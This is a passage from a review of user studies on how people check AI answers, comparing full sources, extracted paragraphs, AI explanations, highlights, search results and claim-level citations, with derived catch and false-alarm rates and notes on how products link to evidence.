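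A forced step might do more good if it takes people to the evidence. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people use an AI assistant that spread misinformation. Some had no way to verify it, some saw only a cue that they could verify it, some had to use a verification feature, and some could choose whether to use it. Using the feature made the false information less credible to people. Because the assistant spread misinformation, the experiment can't show whether the same step would also make people doubt true answers.

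### What the extra attention costs

Every method that makes people more careful also slows them down. The Accenture researchers who saw all three colours took 43% longer than the control group on one summary and 61% longer on the other. When only errors and omissions were marked, the increase was not significant, so most of the delay seems to have come with the purple highlights, which brought no benefit.

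A pause delays every answer, including the correct ones. When a suggestion was wrong, the designs that Buçinca and colleagues tested increased the share of right choices by 19 percentage points. If a 30-second wait did the same for a chatbot that is wrong 3% of the time, it would be worthwhile only if avoiding an error were worth more than 30 / (0.03 × 0.19) seconds of the user's time, or nearly an hour and a half. The wait might be justified for a drug dose, but not for a shop's address.

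Delays and obstacles still burdened users in the newest experiment on them. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) had 24 people write short texts with six deliberately awkward chatbots. One hid its answer again every 15 seconds, and another showed it only while the user held down four keys. All six increased workload and time compared with an ordinary chatbot. They also gave people a stronger sense that the text was their own, but their effects on memory were inconsistent, and Chen and Gero didn't test whether people caught errors.

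Users who are more careful also reject more correct answers. The table shows this for the medical experiment, with rates calculated from people's accuracy, as in the experiment on links. The accuracy figures are estimates from a statistical model, so the sensitivity figures are approximate.

| Answers | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
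| First-person group, hedged | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, plain | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

The hedges made people more suspicious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. That isn't surprising, because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge. Extra suspicion still helps in an experiment where half of the answers are wrong. But if a chatbot were wrong 3% of the time, first-person hedges on a thousand answers would lead people to catch two or three more errors and reject about 29 more right answers. Impersonal hedges would lead them to catch four or five more errors and reject over 110 more right answers.

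The forcing designs probably had a similar drawback. People did better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but they chose the right ingredient overall about as often as before, so they must have done worse when the suggestion was right. Based on the reported averages, people using the forcing designs failed to choose the right ingredient for about 33% of the meals that the AI got right, compared with 28% when they saw its suggestion immediately.

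An accurate mark largely avoids this problem. Xu and colleagues' program flagged 84 quotes, and only 5 of them were correct, so a user who distrusted every flagged quote would rarely be wrong. A designer who can't tell which answers are doubtful should therefore be wary of marking or hedging any of them.

Visible evidence and marks also add clutter. One of the storytelling professionals described the quotes as "a big wall of text", and ratings of information overload rose from 2.2 to 2.9 out of 7 with the underlines, though the increase could be due to chance. Clutter is easier to justify when there are many citations to keep track of. In He and Liu's later experiment, a language model scored essays for critical thinking. Essays written with the sidebar scored lower than those written with the collapsible list when the chatbot gave few citations, and higher when it gave many. By the published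 coefficients, the scores are equal at roughly 18 citations in a session.

Marks can also draw attention away from the unmarked text. Six of the 18 people who used U-Lens worried that following its list broke up their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole answer, and one admitted to not reading the unmarked content very carefully. The Accenture experiment included some unmarked errors, but the article doesn't report separately how many of them people caught.

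Suppose a reader catches 20% of errors when none are marked. When the system marks some of them, the reader catches half of the marked errors but only 5% of the unmarked ones, because the reader has relaxed. If the system marks 60% of the errors, the reader catches 32% of all errors. If it marks only 30%, the reader catches 18.5%, slightly fewer than with no marks.

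## Does taking people to the exact passage help them catch errors?

A coloured underline can mark a doubtful quote, but readers still have to find the lines in the source that show whether it is right. A link to the exact passage spares them most of that search, so checks should get faster. It is less clear that readers will catch more errors, because someone who sees only an extract may miss important context elsewhere in the source.

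### The whole article, three paragraphs or an explanation

Irons and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They had 162 US adults each judge 15 answers that an AI had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. For each article, the answers gave the research location, the digital technology involved, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. The researchers planted errors in the answers, including the swap of Scotland for Alberta.

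A button beside each answer opened supporting information. Only one group of 54 people got the full article, as a searchable PDF. Another group got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording according to BM25, a standard formula for ranking search results. The remaining 54 people got a short AI-written explanation of the answer.

The top three rows of the table are the published averages, and the other rows follow from them.

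| | Full PDF | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct verdict | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Correct verdicts | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Catch rate | 73.7% | 80.7% | 40.5% |
| False alarm rate | 9.1% | 15.9% | 1.9% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

The explanation cut the time by 45%, and the differences in accuracy were not significant, but people still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only 70 of every 100 answers were right, and people accepted 86.5, so they must have accepted at least 16.5 of the 30 wrong ones.

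The exact catch rate takes a little algebra. Let C be the catch rate and F the false alarm rate. Out of 100 answers, people give correct verdicts on 30 × C wrong ones and 70 × (1 − F) right ones. They accept 30 × (1 − C) wrong ones and the same 70 × (1 − F) right ones. Subtracting acceptance from accuracy removes the right answers:

accuracy − acceptance = 30 × C − 30 × (1 − C) = 60 × C − 30

so C = (accuracy − acceptance + 30) / 60. For the three groups, this gives

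- full PDF: (85.7 − 71.5 + 30) / 60 = 73.7%
- three paragraphs: (83.1 − 64.7 + 30) / 60 = 80.7%
- AI explanation: (80.8 − 86.5 + 30) / 60 = 40.5%.

The PDF group accepted 71.5 answers per hundred, of which 7.9 were wrong. They therefore accepted 63.6 of the 70 right answers and rejected the other 6.4, a false alarm rate of 9.1%. All these rates could be off by about a percentage point, because 30% was the average share of wrong answers and Irons and colleagues excluded some responses.

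Irons and colleagues also compared the groups' accuracy on the wrong answers alone, and the results agree with the derived rates. People given the explanation did significantly worse than people given the PDF (by 1.18 standard deviations) or the paragraphs (by 1.78). These effects match the derived gaps of 33 and 40 percentage points if individual catch rates had a standard deviation of roughly 23 to 28 points, which is plausible because each person judged only four or five wrong answers. With that much variation, the paragraphs' seven-point advantage over the PDF could easily be due to chance.

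People took 28% less time with the paragraphs, and there was no sign that they missed more errors, but they did reject more right answers. With the explanation, they rejected almost no right answers but missed most of the errors.

Sensitivity was about the same in all three groups, at least in the pooled averages. The aids mainly shifted people's criterion, as AI recommendations did in Benk and Miller's word puzzles.

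These results cover only people who looked at the evidence, because Irons and colleagues dropped articles for which a participant had mostly ignored the supporting information. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would open a check when offered one. Participants were also members of the public with no stake in the dataset, and professional curators might be less willing to accept an explanation.

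### Fetching evidence and recommending a verdict

Irons and colleagues explain their results using a distinction from automation research between systems that gather information and systems that recommend a decision. People who were shown the paragraphs didn't have to search for them, but still had to make the judgement themselves. The explanation also gave people a judgement, and earlier research suggests that people who receive one become less engaged and notice fewer errors.

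The explanation in this experiment was a particularly poor check. The instructions said that "a different AI" would check each answer and say whether it was correct, but the same model, GPT-OSS-20B, wrote both the answers and the explanations. It was prompted to justify each answer, though sometimes it instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong. Participants had no article to compare the explanation with, so many of the errors they caught were probably ones where the model had not followed its prompt.

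People with explanations also trusted the AI behind the answers more, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.1 for the PDF group and 4.3 for the paragraph group. But they trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the article text. Irons and colleagues suggest that people who kept accepting answers concluded that the AI must be accurate, which may have made them less critical of the next answer.

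Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested explanations more fairly. They showed ChatGPT ten paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked it whether a claim was true, so it could answer no. People had written the claims to be hard to judge. Eighty crowdworkers, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims, half of them false. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

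| What people saw | Time per claim | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | – | 61% | 49% |
| Ten paragraphs | 2.5 min | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 1.0 min | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 2.7 min | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | – | 73% | 56% |

Overall accuracy was again almost identical, at 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. When ChatGPT was wrong, people who saw its explanation did worse than people who saw only the claim.

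Adding the paragraphs to the explanation didn't solve the problem. People spent slightly longer than with the paragraphs alone, so they apparently read some of them, but they were right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. With groups of 16, that is not significantly different from 35% or 54%. It is consistent with Kim and colleagues' experiment, in which an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of plain links. A designer who wants people to use a passage should probably show it before any AI verdict on what it means.

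Reading ChatGPT's arguments for and against a claim made people less likely to follow its mistakes, but also less likely to benefit when it was right. ChatGPT could argue persuasively for a false claim. For example, it invented evidence that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, but correctly ranked him fifth when arguing the other side. Readers had no source to check which argument was right.

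People who saw only an explanation could catch a mistake mainly by noticing that the text contradicted itself. This was their reason in about 41% of the cases where they overruled a wrong explanation. For example, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes false, then gave a place of death and a burial place that matched the claim. Rereading can expose a contradiction like this, but it won't help when a wrong explanation is consistent.

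The paragraphs didn't help much here either, since 54% is little better than guessing. Every claim needed at least two sentences of evidence, and for almost a fifth of the claims the ten paragraphs didn't contain all of it. Readers also had nearly 1,900 words to read. Ten loosely relevant paragraphs are much less specific than an exact passage, which may be one reason people did so much better with the three paragraphs in the other experiment.

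### Single facts and summaries

Irons and colleagues also analysed two kinds of answer separately. The location and the technology were short, single facts, while the threats, the main finding and the recommended actions were lists or summaries that drew on several parts of the article. For single facts, the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. For lists and summaries, the PDF group was significantly more accurate than the explanation group. It was also more accurate than the paragraph group, but that difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

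A summary is harder to check because it contains several claims, and the evidence for them can be in different places. The correct answer about threats to the capercaillie, a large grouse, listed predators, changes in spring weather, and the resulting loss of eggs and chicks. If the three paragraphs mention the predators but not the weather, the reader can't tell whether the AI invented the claim about the weather or the ranking formula left out the relevant paragraph. Readers in doubt may reject the whole answer. This would explain why the paragraph group accepted fewer summaries than the PDF group did, although Irons and colleagues offer this explanation only as speculation.

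Missing evidence can also lead people to accept a false claim, because an extract can rarely show that the events it mentions were the only ones. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, one false claim said that the Bee Gees had toured eleven times. A participant who had both the paragraphs and a correct explanation found a couple of tours in the text but nothing about eleven, and judged the claim true.

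The split between facts and summaries was exploratory and involved only five fields, so it needs replication. For now, it suggests showing an extract when the answer is an address or a date, and either the full source or a separate passage for each claim when the answer is a summary.

### Links between the answer and its source

Readers shown paragraphs in a side panel still have to work out which words go with which claim. Three experiments tested links that make this connection. In each, both groups of answers had the same wording, so any difference should come from the links.

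*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) links numbers in a text to cells in a table. In its method, SymGen, a language model writes a basketball report with placeholders such as "points scored by this player", which a program then replaces with values from the match statistics. Hovering over a number highlights its cell and shows a label for what the number measures.

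The researchers gave 60 people four reports each, two with links and two without. Each report had a 50% chance of containing one wrong number. With links, people took about 20% less time to decide whether a report was correct (1.98 minutes compared with 2.50) and found the task easier. The paper reports that they were equally likely to identify errors with or without links.

The links could have reduced accuracy by ten percentage points without the study detecting it, because each condition contained only about 60 faulty reports. But there is no evidence that people missed more errors in order to finish sooner.

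Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) give a clearer warning in *HoT*. In their method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, a model repeats the user's question with the key facts highlighted, then highlights the same facts wherever they appear in its step-by-step answer. They gave 63 students up to two minutes to judge each of ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw the highlights, and others saw the same answers without them.

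| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47.3 s | 62.4 s |
| Right answers judged correctly | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers judged correctly (catch rate) | 54.8% | 72.2% |
| False alarm rate | 15.5% | 21.2% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.14 | 1.39 |

The highlights cut the students' time by 24%, but the share of errors they caught fell by 17 percentage points. Given how much the students varied, the fall is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gain on right answers could be.

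By contrast, links helped people a great deal in the *Traceable Text* experiment (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024). People read a doctor's note of about 300 words beside an AI summary half as long. Hovering over a phrase in the summary highlighted the matching passage in the note. In one part of the study, the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and the researchers wrote questions that people could answer correctly only if they noticed that the summary and the note disagreed.

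The 20 people in the analysis answered 70% of these questions correctly with links and 12.5% without. With links, they also took 1.8 minutes instead of 2.9. On summaries that medical experts had already corrected, accuracy was 90% with links and 75% without, but the difference was not significant.

The 12.5% is striking because the note was on the screen the whole time and took only a minute or two to read, so having the source available was not enough. People without links were about as confident in their answers as people with them, so most did not realize what they had missed. The size of the effect is uncertain because each percentage comes from 40 responses to the same four questions, which the researchers designed to be tricky. They recorded whether people answered questions about the notes correctly, not whether they rejected the summary, so the 70% does not measure how often people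 caught its errors.

These results probably differ so much because the links led to different kinds of evidence. In one of the medical summaries, the AI wrote that the doctor had ordered blood tests to monitor the patient's blood pressure. The linked line called the blood pressure stable and said to continue as before, so anyone who compared the two could see the problem.

In the arithmetic task, the highlights linked back to the question. They let readers check that the model copied the numbers correctly, but they are almost no help in finding errors in reasoning, such as subtracting instead of adding. Readers who see that the numbers are right may also assume that the whole answer is right.

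The basketball links fall somewhere in between. The number in the report always matches the number in the cell, because the program copied it from there. In a practice example, a report said that Stephen Curry had scored 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage. A reader would have had to look at the label to catch the error, because the numbers matched.

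So a link can open at exactly the right spot and still have little diagnostic power.

### Search results beside the answer

Another approach is to show what other websites say. In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 560 US adults rate the accuracy of nine AI answers from 1 to 5. Each person saw three true answers, three with a minor error and three with a major one. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw a screenshot of the top three Google results for the question. A third had to run the search themselves, starting from a ready-made query they could edit.

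| | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor errors | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major errors | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of false answers by about the same amount whether or not people had done the search themselves, but raised ratings of true answers only when they had. The quality of the results doesn't explain this difference, since about 91% of the results in both groups contained a correct answer. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI offers evidence for its own answers. However, the difference was barely statistically significant, so it may not replicate.

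Supplying results therefore gave most of the benefit without asking users to search, but the benefit was modest. Even with the results in front of them, people rated answers with minor errors about 3.4, on the "accurate" side of the scale.

People also rated the AI lower when they had search results, at about 3.3 compared with 3.6 without. Adding a good check to a chatbot may make users like it less, which would give the company a commercial reason to leave the check out.

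### Evidence for every claim, under time pressure

If summaries are hard to check because they contain several claims, one response is to separate the claims and give evidence for each. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this for questions about scientific papers. It splits the AI's answer into claims and matches them with claims from the papers. Teal cards show the matched claims with their evidence, and red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out. A bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covers.

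The researchers tested PaperTrail with 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each edited two AI drafts of about 300 words on plans for exploring Mars, one with PaperTrail and one with a simpler interface. In the simpler interface, clicking a highlighted sentence brought up the source text word for word. That is close to an exact-passage link, so the experiment tests what claim-by-claim evidence adds to a passage rather than whether passages help.

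Participants trusted the AI less with PaperTrail than with the simpler interface, rating their trust at 3.68 versus 4.22 on a seven-point scale. But they didn't edit the drafts significantly more. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the edited texts scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it. Participants' confidence in their edits didn't differ significantly either.

Time pressure probably explains part of this result. Participants had a guideline of 20 minutes per draft, and more than half mentioned the lack of time in their comments. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to respond to a new question, mainly because a language model had to extract and match the claims. Participants sent about four messages per task, so anyone who typed all four would have spent about six of the 20 minutes waiting. They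 could avoid the wait by choosing from a list of prepared questions.

This response is sensible under the checking rule. Suppose a claim in the draft has a 10% chance of being wrong, and checking it with PaperTrail would expose an error 80% of the time. A 90-second wait is worthwhile only if the error would lose the user more than 90 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 1,125 seconds, or about 19 minutes. That is almost all the time allowed for the task, and errors had no consequences for participants in the study. Participants might have changed more drafts if the same evidence had appeared immediately.

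Martin-Boyle and colleagues also suggest that people fall back on quick, intuitive judgements even when they know they should be careful. This may be true, but the experiment can't show that participants left errors in the text, because the researchers didn't plant any and measured how many words people changed, not whether the changes were improvements. Someone who checked a draft thoroughly, found it accurate and so changed nothing would be counted as relying on it completely.

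Some of the drop in trust may also have come from annoyance with PaperTrail rather than from judging the AI more accurately. People found PaperTrail harder to use, rating its usability 4.48 compared with 5.05, and those who gave low usability ratings also tended to report low trust. One participant called the interface cluttered for a small laptop screen.

### How much speed is worth

In three of these experiments, the faster aid led people to catch fewer errors but also to reject fewer right answers. Whether this produces more correct verdicts depends on how often the AI is wrong. By the published figures, explanations gave more correct verdicts than paragraphs when the AI was wrong less than about 26% of the time in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, and about 30% in the one by Si and colleagues. For the highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested, the threshold was about 25%. They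 similarly argue that highlights should improve accuracy overall because models are usually right.

Current assistants are well below these thresholds on most everyday questions, so a designer who counts correct verdicts will choose the explanation. Suppose 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong and people behave as they did in the experiment by Irons and colleagues. With explanations, they would catch 12 errors and reject 19 right answers. With paragraphs, they would catch 24 errors and reject about 154 right answers. People given explanations would therefore reach over 120 more correct verdicts but miss three times as many errors (18 instead of 6).

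The paragraphs are still the better choice if a false alarm does little harm. Someone who doubts an answer after reading a paragraph could open the PDF of the full article instead of discarding the answer. With paragraphs, people would reject about 178 of the 1,000 answers. If they spent another 46 seconds checking each of those with the PDF, the average time per answer would rise from 33 to about 41 seconds, still less than the 46 seconds it takes to use the PDF every time. None of these experiments tested this combination, though Irons and colleagues recommend offering several kinds of support together.

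None of the seven studies tested map pins, register entries or other official records. SymGen comes closest, because its links lead to single cells in a table of statistics. Short extracts also did not reduce accuracy when the answer was a single fact, and an address is a single fact. A link to the company's register entry would therefore probably save time without making people miss more errors, but this is an extrapolation from studies that used news articles and basketball scores.

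In the table, figures in brackets are for the comparison condition. In Si and colleagues' study, the catch rate is the share of ChatGPT's wrong verdicts that people disagreed with, and the false alarm rate is the share of its right verdicts that they disagreed with. People who saw only the paragraphs didn't know ChatGPT's verdict.

| Study | Check offered (and comparison) | Time saved | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
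|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs (full PDF) | 28% | 81% (74%) | 16% (9%) |
| Irons and colleagues | AI explanation (full PDF) | 45% | 41% (74%) | 2% (9%) |
| Si and colleagues | AI explanation (ten paragraphs) | 60% | 35% (54%) | 13% (21%) |
| Torroba Hennigen and colleagues | Links from numbers to table cells (no links) | about 20% | No difference found | Not reported separately |
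| Nguyen and colleagues | Highlights linking the answer to the question (no highlights) | 24% | 55% (72%) | 16% (21%) |
| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Links from phrases to a medical note (note without links) | 38% on summaries with errors | Not measured; 70% (12.5%) of questions answered correctly | Not measured |
| Nahar and colleagues | Three search results (none) | Not reported | Not measured; lower ratings for false answers | Not measured; no change in ratings for true answers |
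| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Evidence for each claim (source text for each sentence) | Not reported | Not measured; no significant change in editing | Not measured |

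## How can a system choose a check and link straight to it?

A link straight to a company's register entry saves the user a search, but the chatbot's software has to do that search instead. It has to find the claims that need checking, choose a check for each, and build a link that opens at the right words or record. Technical papers and product documentation explain how to do this, but they rarely measure whether users then catch more errors.

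### Splitting the answer into claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) describes Claimify, a program that splits an answer into sentences and uses a language model to discard those that contain nothing verifiable. If a sentence mixes facts with opinion, the model rewrites it to keep only the facts.

Rewriting claims is risky because the model may correct an error along the way. Suppose an answer gives a company's address as 12 Mill Street, but the right number is 21. If the model that extracts the claim writes 21, the system will find a matching register entry, and the user will see a reassuring link beside the wrong address. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) avoids this by instructing the model to copy each claim exactly, even if it looks wrong or contradictory. The method also extracts at most ten claims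 per answer, so some claims in a long answer get no check.

Models also make mistakes when they decide which claims need evidence. In *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for reports written by AI research agents, GPT-5-mini had an F1 score of 79 out of 100 on this task. F1 combines the share of claims needing evidence that the model finds with the share of its picks that are right. If the two shares were equal, the model would miss about one in five claims that need evidence.

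Many verifiable claims aren't worth checking. If a user asks where to get a cello repaired, the answer might mention that a shop opened in 1987, but a wrong year would make no difference to them. A useful test is whether the user would do anything differently if the claim were false. The system has to guess this from the question, which usually makes the user's purpose fairly clear.

### Matching checks to claims

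The type of claim narrows down the possible checks.

| Type of claim | Check | An error the check would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Location of a place | Map pin | The building is real, but the business has moved out |
| Status of a company or licence | Entry in the official register | The status has changed, but nobody has updated the register |
| Law or court ruling | Numbered paragraph of the official text | A later law or appeal has overturned it |
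| Quotation | Highlighted sentence in the source | The speaker takes it back in the next paragraph |
| Figure | Table cell, with its row and column headings | The publisher has since revised the figure |
| Calculation | Recomputation that shows the inputs | The arithmetic is right, but the formula is wrong for the question |
| Opening hours | The place's own live page | The place has closed early today without updating the page |

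To choose between checks, the system needs estimates of how much effort each one takes the user and how likely it is to expose an error. It can't measure that likelihood while answering, because doing so requires claims already known to be wrong. But a designer can estimate it in advance for each type of claim, by collecting known errors and counting how many each check exposes.

That estimate depends on the kinds of error in the collection. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates citation-checking tools, including a simple lookup of the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier. The lookup detected 56.8% of the faulty citations in the first of three difficulty tiers, but only 11.5% and 8.9% in the other two. If an AI's errors were spread evenly across the tiers, the lookup would have a diagnostic power of about 0.26. If 80% were in the first tier, it would be about 0.47.

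Designers can run a small trial to measure how much time and effort a check takes the user. The company's costs also limit what a system can do. In *HALLMARK*, verifying a citation with a language model cost about a hundred times as much as with rule-based tools, which run locally for a fraction of a cent.

With these estimates, the system can apply the checking rule and show the check with the greatest net gain. It should probably show only one check per claim. Participants in He and Liu's study opened few of the sources they saw, so a second link is more likely to distract users than to help them catch an error.

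### Opening the source at the right place

A system can most easily record a passage's location when it retrieves the passage. It can store the positions of the first and last characters, then highlight the text between them when the user opens the source. These positions apply only to the copy the system saved. If the publisher adds a sentence at the top of the live page, every position after it shifts.

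If the system didn't store the position but has a quotation, it can search the document for the same words. An exact search fails over a trivial difference such as a line break, so many systems use approximate matching. A common score is

2 × M / T,

where M is the number of characters that match in the same order and T is the total number of characters in both texts. "12 Mill Street" and "12 Mill St" score 20/24, or 83%. "12 Mill Street" and "21 Mill Street" score 26/28, or 93%. The wrong address therefore gets a better score than the harmless abbreviation, so a system should compare numbers exactly even if it is lenient about everything else.

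Neither kind of matching works well when the answer paraphrases its source. The system can then rank the source's paragraphs with BM25, the keyword formula behind the three paragraphs that Irons and colleagues tested. For each word a paragraph shares with the claim, BM25 adds

w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × r)).

Here w is the weight of the word, which is higher for rare words. f is how often the word appears in the paragraph, and r is the paragraph's length relative to the average. The constant k controls how much repetition matters, and b controls how much length matters. With k = 1.5 and a paragraph of average length, a word that appears once adds w, and one that appears ten times adds only about 2.2 × w.

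BM25 can find evidence against a claim as well as for it. A paragraph saying that an office no longer accepts cash will rank highly for the claim that the office does, and the reader can see the contradiction. But a paragraph that uses "notes and coins" instead of "cash" may not appear in the results.

BM25 also scores each paragraph separately, so the top three may all contain the same part of the evidence and omit the rest. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) instead orders sentences so that readers see enough evidence as early as possible. In its user study, people read fewer sentences and judged claims more accurately than with a standard selection of evidence.

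The system can link to a passage on a live web page with a text fragment, a short addition to the end of the web address. If a link ends in `#:~:text=21%20Mill%20Street`, the browser scrolls to the first place where those words appear and highlights them (%20 stands for a space). All major browsers have supported this since late 2024. Google's web.dev guide *Boldly link where no one has linked before* explains how such links can go wrong. The first match may be the wrong one, so the link sometimes has to include the words just before or after the passage. Websites can opt out, and browsers don't search text inside embedded frames.

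The system should build the link from the wording of the source, not the answer. If the answer gives an address as 12 Mill Street but the register lists 21, a link that searches for "12 Mill Street" finds nothing and opens at the top of the page, so the user has to find the contradiction alone.

For places and official records, an identifier is more reliable than a name, because several companies can share a name but not a registration number. The system can still attach the wrong identifier. A sample response in Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Maps in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists The Italian Place and Hank's Pasta Bar as separate sources but gives both the same web address. This is probably a mistake in the documentation, but the same error in a real answer would send some users to the wrong restaurant.

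### Testing the link before showing it

Software can test whether a link works by opening it without logging in. It can then confirm that the name on the page matches the one in the answer and that the stored words are still there.

Testing whether the passage bears on the claim is harder. A system can give a second model the question and the passage, but not the answer, and compare its reply with the claim. Withholding the answer makes it harder for the second model to simply agree. *VeriFin* (2026), which checks financial calculations, similarly prevents the drafted answer from influencing the facts or formulas in the check. It accepts a formula only from a source such as the company's filing or a curated list, and abstains if no formula has clear authority.

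*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses a simpler method, in which a model reads the claim, searches the web and marks the claim as incorrect if it is uncertain. This probably catches more errors, but it also flags correct claims that are hard to confirm, so warnings based on its verdicts would include false alarms.

If the passage contradicts the claim, the system should correct the answer before the user sees it. If the test is inconclusive, it can link to the whole document or leave the link out.

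### Four ways to check a table cell

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a system that combines several of these techniques. A scientist uploads papers and a list of column headings, and a language model fills in the table. In the agricultural case study, the columns included plants and the insects that attack them. Each cell is short, so the system doesn't have to split long sentences into claims.

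SCILIRE offers several ways to check a cell. The quickest is a score that shows how closely the cell's text matches something in the paper. The next quickest is to read the three paragraphs that BM25 ranks highest, with the matching words in bold. The scientist can also open the PDF or ask for an AI explanation. Some users preferred the paragraphs and others the PDF, which supports letting people choose, at least when they are experts with many cells to check.

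The match score can miss serious errors. If a paper discusses two plants and the AI pairs an insect with the wrong one, the insect's name and the plant's name both appear in the paper, so both cells get a perfect score. The paragraphs are a better check here, because they may show which plant the insect attacks.

SCILIRE also uses the scientists' corrections as examples for later papers. In the environmental case study, the share of values the user edited fell from 35% in the first round to 3% in the last, and the time per paper fell from 13 minutes to 3. In the medical case study, the share edited rose from 12% to 25%, and the time per paper rose from 6 minutes to 9. Bölücü and colleagues write that edits and time both fell in three of the four case studies, but in their figures time fell in only two.

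These figures don't show how many errors the checks exposed. Fewer edits could mean that the AI made fewer mistakes or that the scientists had stopped looking as closely. Irons and colleagues planted errors in their experiment, which makes it better evidence. People in it caught about twice as many errors with the paragraphs as with an AI explanation.

### What current products provide

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all let developers build apps whose answers link to sources. Their documentation describes what developers receive and must display, which may differ from what users see in the companies' own chatbots.

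Google's Gemini models can look up places in Google Maps and return each place's name and a link along with the answer. Google Cloud's version also returns the place's identifier. Developers must put the sources immediately after the text they support and let users view them within one interaction. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools text attribution guidelines* also provide a title and, where applicable, a link for routes and weather. The rules for Maps answers require a text link but not a map pin, though Firebase (2026), Google's platform for app developers, shows how to add numbered pins.

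These rules control where a link appears, not whether the claim is right. Google Cloud warns that the information may differ from actual conditions at the venue. The answer and the link draw on the same data, so opening the link can show that Gemini misread an entry, but not that the entry is wrong. Some claims may have no source. In Google Cloud's sample response, the first sentence about a restaurant has a source, but the next sentence, which gives its star rating, doesn't.

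Developers also have to turn the feature on. For newer models, Google charges $14 per thousand searches after the first 5,000 each month, and a single question can trigger several searches.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that comes closer to an exact-passage link. The developer supplies documents, and Claude's answer includes the passages that support each claim. The model only indicates which passage it is citing, and software extracts the text, so the model can't misquote it. The citation gives character positions for plain text, page numbers for a PDF, and block numbers for a document that the developer has divided into blocks. A developer could make each row of a register a separate block, so that a citation points to a single record.

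Another version of the documentation also guarantees that citations contain "valid pointers to the provided documents". A tutorial by Anthropic promises that the feature won't cite documents or locations that the developer didn't supply. A citation can meet both promises and still point to a passage that doesn't support the claim. Anthropic doesn't guarantee a citation for every value when a developer asks Claude to extract data. The feature also can't cite scanned PDFs that contain no readable text.

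OpenAI's web search returns the title and address of each cited page. It also returns character positions, but these mark where the citation belongs in the answer, not where the evidence is on the page, so a developer who wants to link to the exact passage has to find it separately. OpenAI requires citations to be clearly visible and clickable. It also lets developers limit a search to up to 100 websites, so an app about licences could search only official sites. Developers can search saved pages instead of live ones, but a user who follows the link may find that the page has changed since it was saved.

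According to *Deep Linked Citations*, from the workplace search company Glean, a citation can include the exact words from a company document. If the match is uncertain, the system cites only the document, to avoid misleading users. Clicking the citation still opens the document, but Glean doesn't guarantee that it will open at the right page. None of this documentation reports whether users catch more errors.

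### Renewing a licence

Suppose someone asks where to renew a driving licence, and the assistant replies:

"You can renew it at the Harbour Road office, which is open until 6 pm on Thursdays. You'll need to bring proof of address. The visit usually takes about ten minutes."

The table lists the best check for each of the four claims, chosen by applying the checking rule to invented numbers. An error in any of the first three claims would waste an hour.

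| Claim | Best check | p | d | L (seconds) | c (seconds) | Net gain (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office renews driving licences | Its row in the agency's list of services | 5% | 0.9 | 3,600 | 12 | +150 |
| It is open until 6 pm on Thursdays | The office's live page | 8% | 0.8 | 3,600 | 10 | +220 |
| Renewal requires proof of address | The highlighted sentence in the agency's instructions | 4% | 0.9 | 3,600 | 12 | +118 |
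| The visit takes about ten minutes | Visitors' reviews | 30% | 0.2 | 600 | 60 | −24 |

A map pin would be a quicker check for the first claim, at about 5 seconds. However, it wouldn't show the most likely error, which is that the office exists but doesn't renew licences. If the pin exposed one error in ten, its net gain would be only 13 seconds.

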